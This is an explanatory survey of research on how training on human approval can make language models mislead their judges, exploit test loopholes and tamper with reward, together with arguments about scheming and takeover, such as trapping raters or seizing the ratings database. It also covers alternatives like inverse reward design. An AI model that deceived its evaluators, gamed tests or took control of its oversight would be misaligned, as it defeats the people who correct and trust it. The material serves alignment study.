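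### Testing the whole process on people

The studies of sycophancy each cover part of the process, such as the data, the reward model or the effect on users. Wen and colleagues followed it from training to human judgement, on tasks with known answers. They tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, even if nobody intends it to. Earlier evidence that models could mislead people often came from models that researchers had deliberately steered to do so. Sharma and colleagues, for example, explicitly told the model to deceive when they tested this on people.

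Two of the three set-ups used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. The third set-up used programming problems, where a program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

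- In one question-answering set-up, the reward model had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such passages.
- In the other, it had learned from general Chatbot Arena votes.
- In the programming set-up, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. The researchers had noticed that people checking a program wrote only 2.4 tests on average, usually simple ones.

The programming reward imitated a human judge well. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). The full set of tests correlated less closely with people's verdicts (0.49).

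The researchers trained small models with about 7 billion parameters, then recruited 35 experienced readers to check answers and 10 students with Python experience to check programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more money for correct decisions, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after training. The error rate below is how often people's verdicts were wrong. The false positive rate is how often they approved a wrong output, calculated on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

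| Set-up | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly improved. In the first set-up, readers made more errors after training than they would have by guessing at random.

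Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed the kind of mistake the models made. Before training, a model might argue for one answer and then drift into defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up looked more relevant. In one case, invented statistics persuaded a reader that a wrong answer was right. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test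 a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the models' internal activations. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on these models. A detector that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that become convincing through training on approval.

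### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned whether this training was ordinary. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the original code on the question-answering task, their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code turned out to cut off each passage, usually a story, after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story.

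The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training could reward almost nothing except arguments that sounded good. The human evaluators had access to the whole story, so the experiment's design made the reward model a poor substitute for them.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the set-up that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment.

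This shows that the original result depends on the details, but not exactly which ones. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut text from the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original code. They say at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. This run contradicts that claim, because the reward hacking disappeared even though the text was missing. The new model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

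They also ran no human study. Higher accuracy means fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones could still have become more convincing. Suppose that the false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The share of all answers that were wrong but approved would have been

0.51 × 0.467 = 24% before training, and
0.28 × 0.702 = 20% after it.

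People would have approved slightly fewer mistakes overall, although each mistake would have been harder to catch. Only a test with human evaluators could show whether this happened.

The critics didn't repeat the other two set-ups. The task-specific reward model also wasn't given the stories, so they see no reason to trust that result more. In the programming set-up, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

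The original researchers replied that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate. They wanted to simulate weak supervision, in which a person with little time can't check a long article. They said that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power may have to do the same. They still considered the misleading behaviour unintended, stressing that they had never instructed the models to deceive or trained them on examples of deception, and that no reward explicitly favoured it.

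That is a fair answer to the charge that they built deception in, but a weaker one to the charge that the training was unrealistic. A hurried judge can at least look up a quotation, which a reward model can't do without the story. The paper called its method standard and didn't discuss the missing text. An appendix lists the inputs without mentioning the stories, but it also leaves them out for the policy, which did receive part of each one, so readers could hardly have spotted the problem. The control that rewarded true correctness didn't expose it either.

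The human measurements are still valid. People who had the full text and a reason to be careful approved far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the same models before training. This shows that optimising a reward that isn't checked against the facts can produce mistakes that also fool people who could have checked them. The experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF does this by default, and the size of the effect on question-answering is a poor guide to what a developer should expect. The programming result is more reliable because its reward did depend on running the program and closely matched how people judged.

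Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems. They attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. The Arena figures on invalid moral claims also suggest that this difference matters, though Arena voters aren't paid annotators and the datasets differ in other ways.

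Fluri later co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies in this area aren't yet a sound basis for critical safety decisions. For the question-answering result, stronger evidence would mean training with full stories and then giving the answers to human evaluators with three minutes each. Chandna and colleagues had a tight academic budget, and each of their training runs with longer texts used eight high-end processors for about three days.

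## Whether a system trained on approval comes to aim at approval

The failures described so far can occur even if the system isn't seeking approval. A further claim is that training gives the system approval as a goal. Such a system would choose whatever it predicts people will approve of, including actions it never tried in training.

Suppose three assistants install software and earn equally good marks. The first aims at software that works. The second aims at good marks. The third has no overall aim, only a large set of habits that earned good marks in the past. If each got access to the file that stores the marks, the second would edit it. The first would have no reason to, and the third probably wouldn't, because none of its habits apply. Their training records could be identical, so a developer can't tell from the marks which kind of assistant training has produced.

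### The argument for catastrophe

*AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, discusses human feedback in point 20. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn the errors too. If it then maximised those ratings perfectly, Yudkowsky writes, "that kills" the raters. He argues that people aren't on course to solve the problems on his list in time, though he doesn't claim that any of them would be impossible to solve given a century and unlimited retries.

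Eli Tyre didn't see why biased ratings would be lethal, and asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth to explain. Their dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, supplies steps missing from the argument in point 20.

1. Human verdicts err systematically, and in some situations they are very far from what people want.
2. A capable system can model the process that produces the verdicts, including its errors.
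3. Wherever verdicts and success differ in training, pursuing high verdicts earns more reward than pursuing success, so training favours a system that pursues verdicts.
4. After training, the system pursues high verdicts with means that it didn't have before.

Wentworth describes three possible outcomes, depending on what the system's concept of the rating process refers to. If it refers to an imagined person looking at snapshots of the world, the system arranges whatever the cameras would see and can do anything with the rest. If it refers to the actual raters, the system locks them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. If it refers to the database of ratings, the system takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up.

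In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth calls the first kind of ending a "Potemkin village world", which looks amazing but has nothing behind the facade. It might not even contain living people, because real people, even happy ones, sometimes do things that would look bad to a judge.

Point 20 is conditional, as Wentworth notes. It describes what happens if a system optimises hard for ratings, and it could be true even if training never produces such a system. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky himself expects training to give a system some alien aim rather than the aim of getting high ratings.

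### How far verdicts go wrong

Tyre accepts that a reward model would be wrong in places, but expects people to lose only some value there. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests the ratings are slightly off. He recalls research in which people badly underestimated how much a long commute would affect their happiness, and overestimated the lasting effect of a crippling injury. He thinks mild optimisation of people's ratings has already helped to produce a modern economy in which most people are visibly well off but often not very happy, though he doesn't claim that such misjudgements lead to extinction.

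A reader's comment on the dialogue gives a more extreme example. If you ask people how much we should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, most will say there is no limit. That answer is harmless in conversation because nobody acts on it. A system that took it literally would spend everything on one child and leave nothing for the others.

But the people who gave that answer would presumably object as soon as they saw the result. An error of this kind can be lethal only if the system acts before anyone can object, or controls what people see. So the first premise doesn't support the conclusion of catastrophe without the fourth.

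### Whether models learn what a scorer accepts

The second premise has some direct evidence when the judge is a computer program. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven language models to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and the researchers left three loopholes in the testing software. For instance, a program could return an object coded to count as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The researchers measured true success with a complete set of tests that they didn't use in training. The models were given only the problems and had to discover the loopholes themselves.

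The model studied most closely had 14 billion parameters, and its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100, then fell to 12%.

At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs. They asked it whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole, if any, it used. Two AI graders marked the replies. The abilities appeared in this order:

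| What the model did | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judged whether programs were correct | 27 |
| Predicted what the tests would accept | 47 |
| Explained how a loophole worked | 103 |
| Exploited loopholes in at least a quarter of its own programs | 164 |

The model's assessments of programs that used a loophole also changed. At step 40 it called 82% of them correct, but by step 200 it called only 14% correct and 74% wrong. In one example from step 140, the model wrote that it wasn't solving the problem but that the tests would accept its program, and then submitted the program.

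At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model shifted to the one that remained. When they rewarded true success, the share of programs that exploited a loophole fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. After 80 steps of rewarding true success, they brought back the flawed reward. Frequent exploitation returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

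Beigi and colleagues also removed the patterns of internal activity associated with these three abilities. This lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points and left ordinary coding ability nearly intact, so the model was probably using what it had learned about the tests. But it also failed more problems outright, and they don't consider the intervention a clean fix.

None of this establishes what the model was aiming at. A student who knows what an examiner looks for may still care about the subject. Beigi and colleagues describe what they found as a capability, which a model could use to satisfy both the tests and the task, or only the tests. The quick relapse doesn't settle the question either, because a habit that training had suppressed could also return quickly once it was rewarded again.

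It is also uncertain how far the result carries over to human judges. A loophole in testing software works every time and so gives training a clear signal, whereas a trick that fools people works on some of them some of the time, and those who notice it may start watching for it. Since developers usually train against a reward model, a system might also learn to predict the reward model's peculiarities instead of a person's.

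On the other hand, language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like before anyone rates them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out, from short descriptions, the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement. To do this, it needed some way of predicting how a user would judge its responses, although those users were language models too. Models can probably learn in some detail what people approve of, but the sequence of steps that Beigi and colleagues observed may differ when the judges are people.

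### Whether approval becomes the aim

Wentworth expects a capable system to have a concept of human happiness, or of whatever else the ratings stand for, and a separate concept of how the ratings come about. In every training example where the two lead to different actions, the system gets more reward by acting on the second. Training therefore favours a system that pursues ratings, even if it understands what the ratings were for. Christiano, Cotra and Xu made a similar argument about a system's answers, rather than its aims, in their work on eliciting latent knowledge.

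Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, thinks that this misunderstands what reward does. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such systems. In the simplest version of the methods he discusses, each action changes the network's weights by

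α × R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward, R, and the step size, α, determine how far to move them. The policy receives s as its input and never needs to receive R.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led the robot to the bin, and these are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened an interest in the button. A robot that aims at tidying might even avoid pressing the button, since the reward would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

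Wentworth argues that training selects for high reward, whatever happens inside the system. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always goes with it. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours going to red objects just as much as pursuing reward.

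This answer works only if reward always matches the goal, and with human judges it doesn't. Suppose a correct answer earns approval in 980 of 1,000 training tasks, and only flattery earns it in the other 20. A system that aims at correct answers earns approval 980 times. A system that aims at approval earns it 1,000 times, but so does one that aims at correct answers and has a habit of flattering certain users. Training rules out the first system but doesn't favour either of the other two.

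In a post on how training selects motivations, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly observes that several motivations would produce behaviour that training favours. A system might pursue reward, follow a mixture of habits suited to different contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. So the third premise needs a further reason to think training would produce a general aim at approval rather than one of these other motivations.

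Wentworth's reason is that habits don't generalise. He thinks a system can cope with unfamiliar situations only to the extent that it has a model of the world, searches for plans, and judges them by some concept. People also rely heavily on instincts, but he expects AI systems to do so less, especially if developers keep training them after they become highly capable. He allows that a system might remain a jumble of habits if its big gain in ability came after training, for example from better prompts. Tyre isn't convinced, because GPT-4 was already fairly general and he guesses that it worked more like a set of overlapping rules of thumb.

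Tyre also suggests that simpler aims may form first and persist. Early in training, a system has no detailed model of the rating process, but it could already learn not to hurt people. But he notes that the system would have to generalise just the right amount. If it learns only that stabbing people with pine-handled knives is bad, it may consider a birch-handled knife acceptable. If it learns to respect people's bodies, it is much safer. If it generalises further, to the process that produced these lessons, it treats each lesson only as evidence of what the raters would approve of. Tyre doesn't identify anything that would make learning stop at respect for people's bodies.

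Turner once made a related argument about timing but has since withdrawn it. He later pointed out on his website, TurnTrout, that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. They might also imitate the stereotype of an AI that always tries to get reward. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them. But language models have also read about kindness and honesty before anyone rates their answers, so his point weakens the timing argument without showing that models would come to aim at approval instead.

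The training method may also matter. Some algorithms keep a table of how much reward is reachable from each situation and use it to choose actions. If a drug on the other side of the world brings a huge reward, such a learner will eventually travel there to take it. Turner replies that this is guaranteed only for learners that explore everything, and that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The online writer Gwern disagrees with Turner about how special such cases are and, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

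### Punishing lies or punishing detection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, supports Wentworth's conclusion with a different argument. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that when rewards depend only on visible behaviour or the state of the world, the system being trained can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

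To see how this works, say that an undetected lie earns an assistant 2 points more than the truth would, and a detected lie earns it 10 points less. If the chance of detection is c, lying changes its expected reward by

2(1 − c) − 10c = 2 − 12c.

This is positive when c is below 1/6, so training teaches the assistant to lie whenever it is less than about 17% likely to get caught. A larger penalty would lower the threshold but not remove it.

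Byrnes expects the system to learn that breaking rules undetected is good in general, and to extend this to much worse actions, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. The calculation doesn't establish this, because a set of habits about when to lie would earn the same reward as an aim at approval. However, the system would need a fairly good model of the judge to tell safe lies from risky ones in many different situations, and the habits would be harmful even without the aim.

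In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks why people don't all end up like this. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would still refuse. Byrnes thinks this is because human rewards don't depend only on behaviour. People get a small reward from imagining how they would look to their friends, perhaps thousands of times a day, so even a secret misdeed feels bad. If he is right, people's desire for approval guides their behaviour even when nobody is watching, and ordinary training on verdicts has no equivalent.

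His argument is mainly about a future kind of AI with learning methods like the brain's. He thinks it applies equally to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

Byrnes also describes a trade-off that affects Tyre's hope that early aims persist. The longer training shapes a system's desires to fit the reward, the more the system exploits the reward's errors. Stopping early leaves more of its first desires in place, but these depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, and they may extend to new situations in ways nobody intended. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution.

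### Evidence about pursuing reward

Turner thinks people often misread the evidence because "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimisation, the system tries to raise the reward for its own sake, such as by rewriting the code that calculates it. On TurnTrout, he argues that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained mostly fits the definition of specification gaming, since it exploited gaps in the tests and never had to choose between reward and completing the task.

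Turner cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, as evidence that models don't optimise reward. Researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards changing its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is some evidence against a strong aim at reward, but a model might also leave the code alone because it doesn't recognise the opportunity or expects someone to notice. Changing the code is also only one way of pursuing reward.

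Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at approval either. If a model writes that an action will bring it a higher reward, it may mean only that it wants to do well at the task, or it may be repeating descriptions of AI systems from other texts. It could also want reward as a means to some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of "reward-seeking-like motivations" are beginning to appear, but cautions that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as caring about reward itself.

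Turner has published a prediction that would count against him if it failed. It would fail if someone showed that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a system that chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when offered a clear choice, in a wide range of settings. The system would also have to interfere with the reward itself, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns it, without having been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. Deceiving a human judge could count, but researchers would have to rule out a simple habit of telling people what they like to hear.

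### What an all-knowing judge would leave open

Wentworth thinks that judges who never made mistakes would roughly remove the difficulty described in point 20, but would still leave a system's aim undetermined. With an all-knowing judge, J equals V on every training example, so a system that aims at success earns exactly the same reward as one that aims at favourable verdicts.

| Situation | True success | Recorded verdict | Appears in training |
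|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, honest verdict | High | High | Yes |
| Bad work, honest verdict | Low | Low | Yes |
| Bad work, and the system controls the record | Low | High | No |

The all-knowing judge in the third row knows that the work is bad, but the system has taken over the record or is forcing the judge's hand onto the button, so the judge's knowledge doesn't make the verdict accurate. The two systems would act differently in this situation, but the training data contain no examples of it, so something else has to determine which aim the system acquires. For instance, one aim may be simpler for a network to represent.

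Better judges are still worth having because they remove a pressure towards the wrong aim, even though they don't add any towards the right one. Tyre asks whether it would be enough if the judges knew everything the AI knows, as they would if the problem of eliciting latent knowledge were solved. Wentworth answers "maybe". Training might then favour systems that never think about the consequences people would dislike, leaving the judges nothing to find.

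### When the system leaves training

Tyre objects to the fourth premise, arguing that training would penalise the catastrophic plans. If developers put a system in a simulation and it locked the simulated raters into thumbs-up suits, the real raters would give it a very low mark.

Wentworth answers that such a test could reinforce the wrong reasoning. A system that models its training well will account for the possibility that it is in a simulation. It can predict that the real raters outside would mark it down for locking up the simulated people, so it leaves them alone, and training rewards that reasoning. After deployment, the same reasoning favors locking up the real raters, because then nobody is left outside to mark it down. The system can behave this way without lying or planning beyond its current task.

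This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on simulated tests, but it arises only if the third premise holds, the system already aims at ratings, and it can both tell a simulation from reality and overpower the people involved. It is also unclear what a system that aims at ratings would do when nobody is giving any. Wentworth's three endings depend on the system still trying to bring about high ratings, real or imagined, but a system that cares only about the rating for its current task may have nothing to pursue when there is no rating.

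Turner and Yudkowsky largely agree about what would happen if a powerful system aimed at people's evaluations. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner argues that nobody should try to build such a system. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing what she would evaluate as hard work, so he has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The other cares about working hard, and although he can still be fooled about whether he is doing so, he isn't looking for ways to fool anybody.

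Turner doubts that a better grader would solve the problem. He is about 95% confident that people won't manage to train a grader that can withstand a system of similar intelligence trying to fool it, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He takes this as a reason not to build systems that aim at evaluations, but says developers can still use evaluations as rewards during training.

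The mother then has to produce the second kind of child, and praise may be her only means of doing so. If she praises what looks like hard work, he may come to care about long hours at his desk. Even perfectly accurate praise might leave him with a slightly different aim. Wentworth describes this as the second of two problems in *Why Agent Foundations?*, using the example that evolution selected people for having children, yet people use condoms. But a child who cares too much about long hours has no particular reason to hide this from his mother, so she has a better chance of noticing the mistake while she can still correct it.

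## Alternatives to making the verdict the objective

Critiques, debate and hindsight feedback are meant to make verdicts more accurate, while quantilizers limit how strongly a system pursues good verdicts and MONA limits how far ahead it pursues them. All of these methods still reward the system for getting a good verdict. A developer could instead have the system pursue true success, V, and treat the verdict as evidence about what V is. Or the developer could do without a judge and reward something a computer can check.

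### Learning what a person wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities by watching what she does. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it learns that she wants coffee and can bring her some, without starting to want coffee for itself.

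In one of their examples, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot thinks θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. A batch of 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, and a mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes the 90 staples.

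A person who knows that the robot is learning from her may act differently than she would alone. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two staples. But the robot would respond by making 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. She therefore does better by making one of each, giving up 0.02 to send a clearer message. A parent who says "well done" to a toddler is also sending a message, and a learner in this game can interpret it as one.

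### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a reward someone has written down. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well where she tests it. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward gives lava either no penalty or an arbitrary value. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into the lava.

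Inverse reward design treats Alice's formula as a clue to what she meant. It assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × S),

where S is the average true success of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and β is how good the robot takes Alice to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

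Two possible true rewards that differ only in whether they penalise lava give every path the same score in a world without lava. Alice's formula is equally likely under both, so the update doesn't change the odds between them. The robot therefore remains uncertain about how bad lava is. It samples rewards that Alice might have meant and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across the sample.

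In small simulated worlds, this robot mostly avoided lava, even when its sensors had no category for it. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the familiar types. Its caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it would do better to ask Alice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends explaining the trade-off and asking for confirmation when the inferred reward is very uncertain, for instance before changing a route in a communications network.

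The method would probably not have helped with the robot hand, because it assumes that the stated reward led to good behaviour in training, and the hand learned its fake grasp during training. The system would have treated the fake grasp as what people wanted. The researchers acknowledge that their simple model of the designer's errors doesn't allow for systematic ones.

### A judge who likes polish

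A system can apply Bayes' rule to verdicts too. Suppose 60% of an AI system's answers are right, and it can either leave an answer plain or polish its style without changing the content. The judge behaves as follows.

| Answer | Approved if right | Approved if wrong | Approved overall | Chance that an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 28% | 65% | 83% |
| Polished | 98% | 98% | 98% | 60% |

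For plain answers, the last column comes from

(0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.28) = 0.54 / 0.652 = 0.83.

A system that maximises approval will polish every answer, since polish raises its approval rate from 65% to 98%. A system that maximises correctness and has an accurate model of the judge gets no information from the approval of a polished answer, because the judge would almost certainly have approved it whether or not it was right. If this system can replace a rejected answer with a fresh one, it will leave its answers plain. It submits plain answers until the judge approves one, which makes it right 83% of the time and takes about one and a half attempts on average. If it has only one attempt, it has no reason to prefer a polished answer or a plain one, because either has a 60% chance of being right.

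This advantage disappears if the system has the wrong model of the judge. Say it believes that the judge still approves only 28% of wrong answers when they are polished. It will then calculate that an approved polished answer is right with probability

(0.60 × 0.98) / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.28) = 0.588 / 0.70 = 0.84.

This is slightly better than the 83% for plain answers, so the system polishes every answer, and only 60% of its approved answers are correct. It does the same thing as the system that maximises approval, even though its objective is to give correct answers.

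The system might notice a problem, since it expected the judge to approve 70% of polished answers and the judge approved 98%. But it could also explain the difference by assuming that polishing corrects every mistake, because the judge it imagines would then approve exactly 98%. It's impossible to determine from the verdicts alone whether polishing fools the judge or makes the answers right, so someone would have to check some polished answers in another way.

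### How much a wrong model matters

Nobody has a perfect model of how people judge, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it sometimes is, but not always, for systems that infer people's values from their actions. A model of a person can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a very large error about their values. But to construct such a case, they had to place the person's quirks at exactly the actions the system observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

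They also prove that, under a further assumption, the expected squared error about the person's values is at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction, and c depends on how strongly the person's choices respond to their values. Halving D then halves the limit on the error. Roughly, the assumption is that if making chocolate more valuable has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, making it more valuable still won't make them more likely to pick vanilla again. Many natural biases in their experiments satisfied it, but they also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

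This is reassuring only when the system's model of the judge is roughly accurate. In the polish example, the system predicts that the judge will reject 72% of wrong polished answers, but the judge rejects only 2%.

Misjudging the kind of mistake a person makes can be especially harmful. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares systems that correctly model how a simulated person is irrational with systems that assume the person makes only random slips. The damage from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they didn't look far enough ahead to see a large one. A system that assumes they saw both will infer that the large one isn't much better, while a system that accounts for the short-sightedness will not.

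### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers often know about a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and can subtract it from the reward. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates a separate bias for each person who labels the data, but in its experiments, correcting for length left a bias towards a second attribute in place.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. As they raised the penalty to full strength, the model changed as follows.

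| | No penalty | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that removing expressions of doubt makes an answer shorter, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

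A developer who checked only length would have called the correction a success, and one who ran a standard multiple-choice test might have too, because the model's accuracy there didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The same corrected reward can produce good or bad results depending on the model that trains on it. To tell which has happened, the developer has to check several features of the trained model's output besides the one the correction targeted.

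None of the 30 published works surveyed reported enough evidence to show that such a correction had worked cleanly. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, so the size of the drop may not be typical. But it gives a reason to distrust a model of the judge that includes only the errors somebody has already noticed.

### Values and mistakes

More verdicts might seem to be the way to find the remaining errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why they won't be enough on their own. Recall the man who gave a high mark to confident instructions that left out the earth wire. At least three accounts of him fit his behaviour:

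- He wants a safe lamp, and the confident tone misled him.
- He wants instructions that sound confident, and he judged them perfectly.
- He wants the opposite of a safe lamp and confident instructions, and always picks what is worst by his own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as π = p(R), where R is what the person values and p, the planner, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. One possible planner produces π whatever R is, so even knowing what the person would do in every possible situation doesn't rule out any values.

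When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account of a person's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help identify the person's values. One account says that the person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the most valuable action. Its program needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and no account can be much shorter, because every account has to reproduce that behaviour. If we reverse both the values and the planner, so that the person seeks the worst outcome under the opposite values, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer.

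The account most people would find sensible is probably more complicated. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision and explain, for instance, why seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A system that prefers simple accounts will therefore tend to choose a useless one. This last step is an argument, not a proof, and the measure of simplicity depends on using a reasonable programming language.

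People nevertheless recognise each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others value and what counts as rational, which don't come from observing behaviour. Defining V as a better-informed verdict relies on the assumption that the lower mark the man would give if he knew about the earth wire counts for more than the mark he gave, although both are only behaviour. A developer has to build in such an assumption because it can't be learned from verdicts alone, however many there are.

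### Assistants that don't see the goal

Games like the one with the paperclips, now called assistance games, are also hard to solve. The robot has to plan for every goal the person might have, and early experiments used only a handful of goals. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to compute solutions, which also let them drop the assumption that the person is rational.

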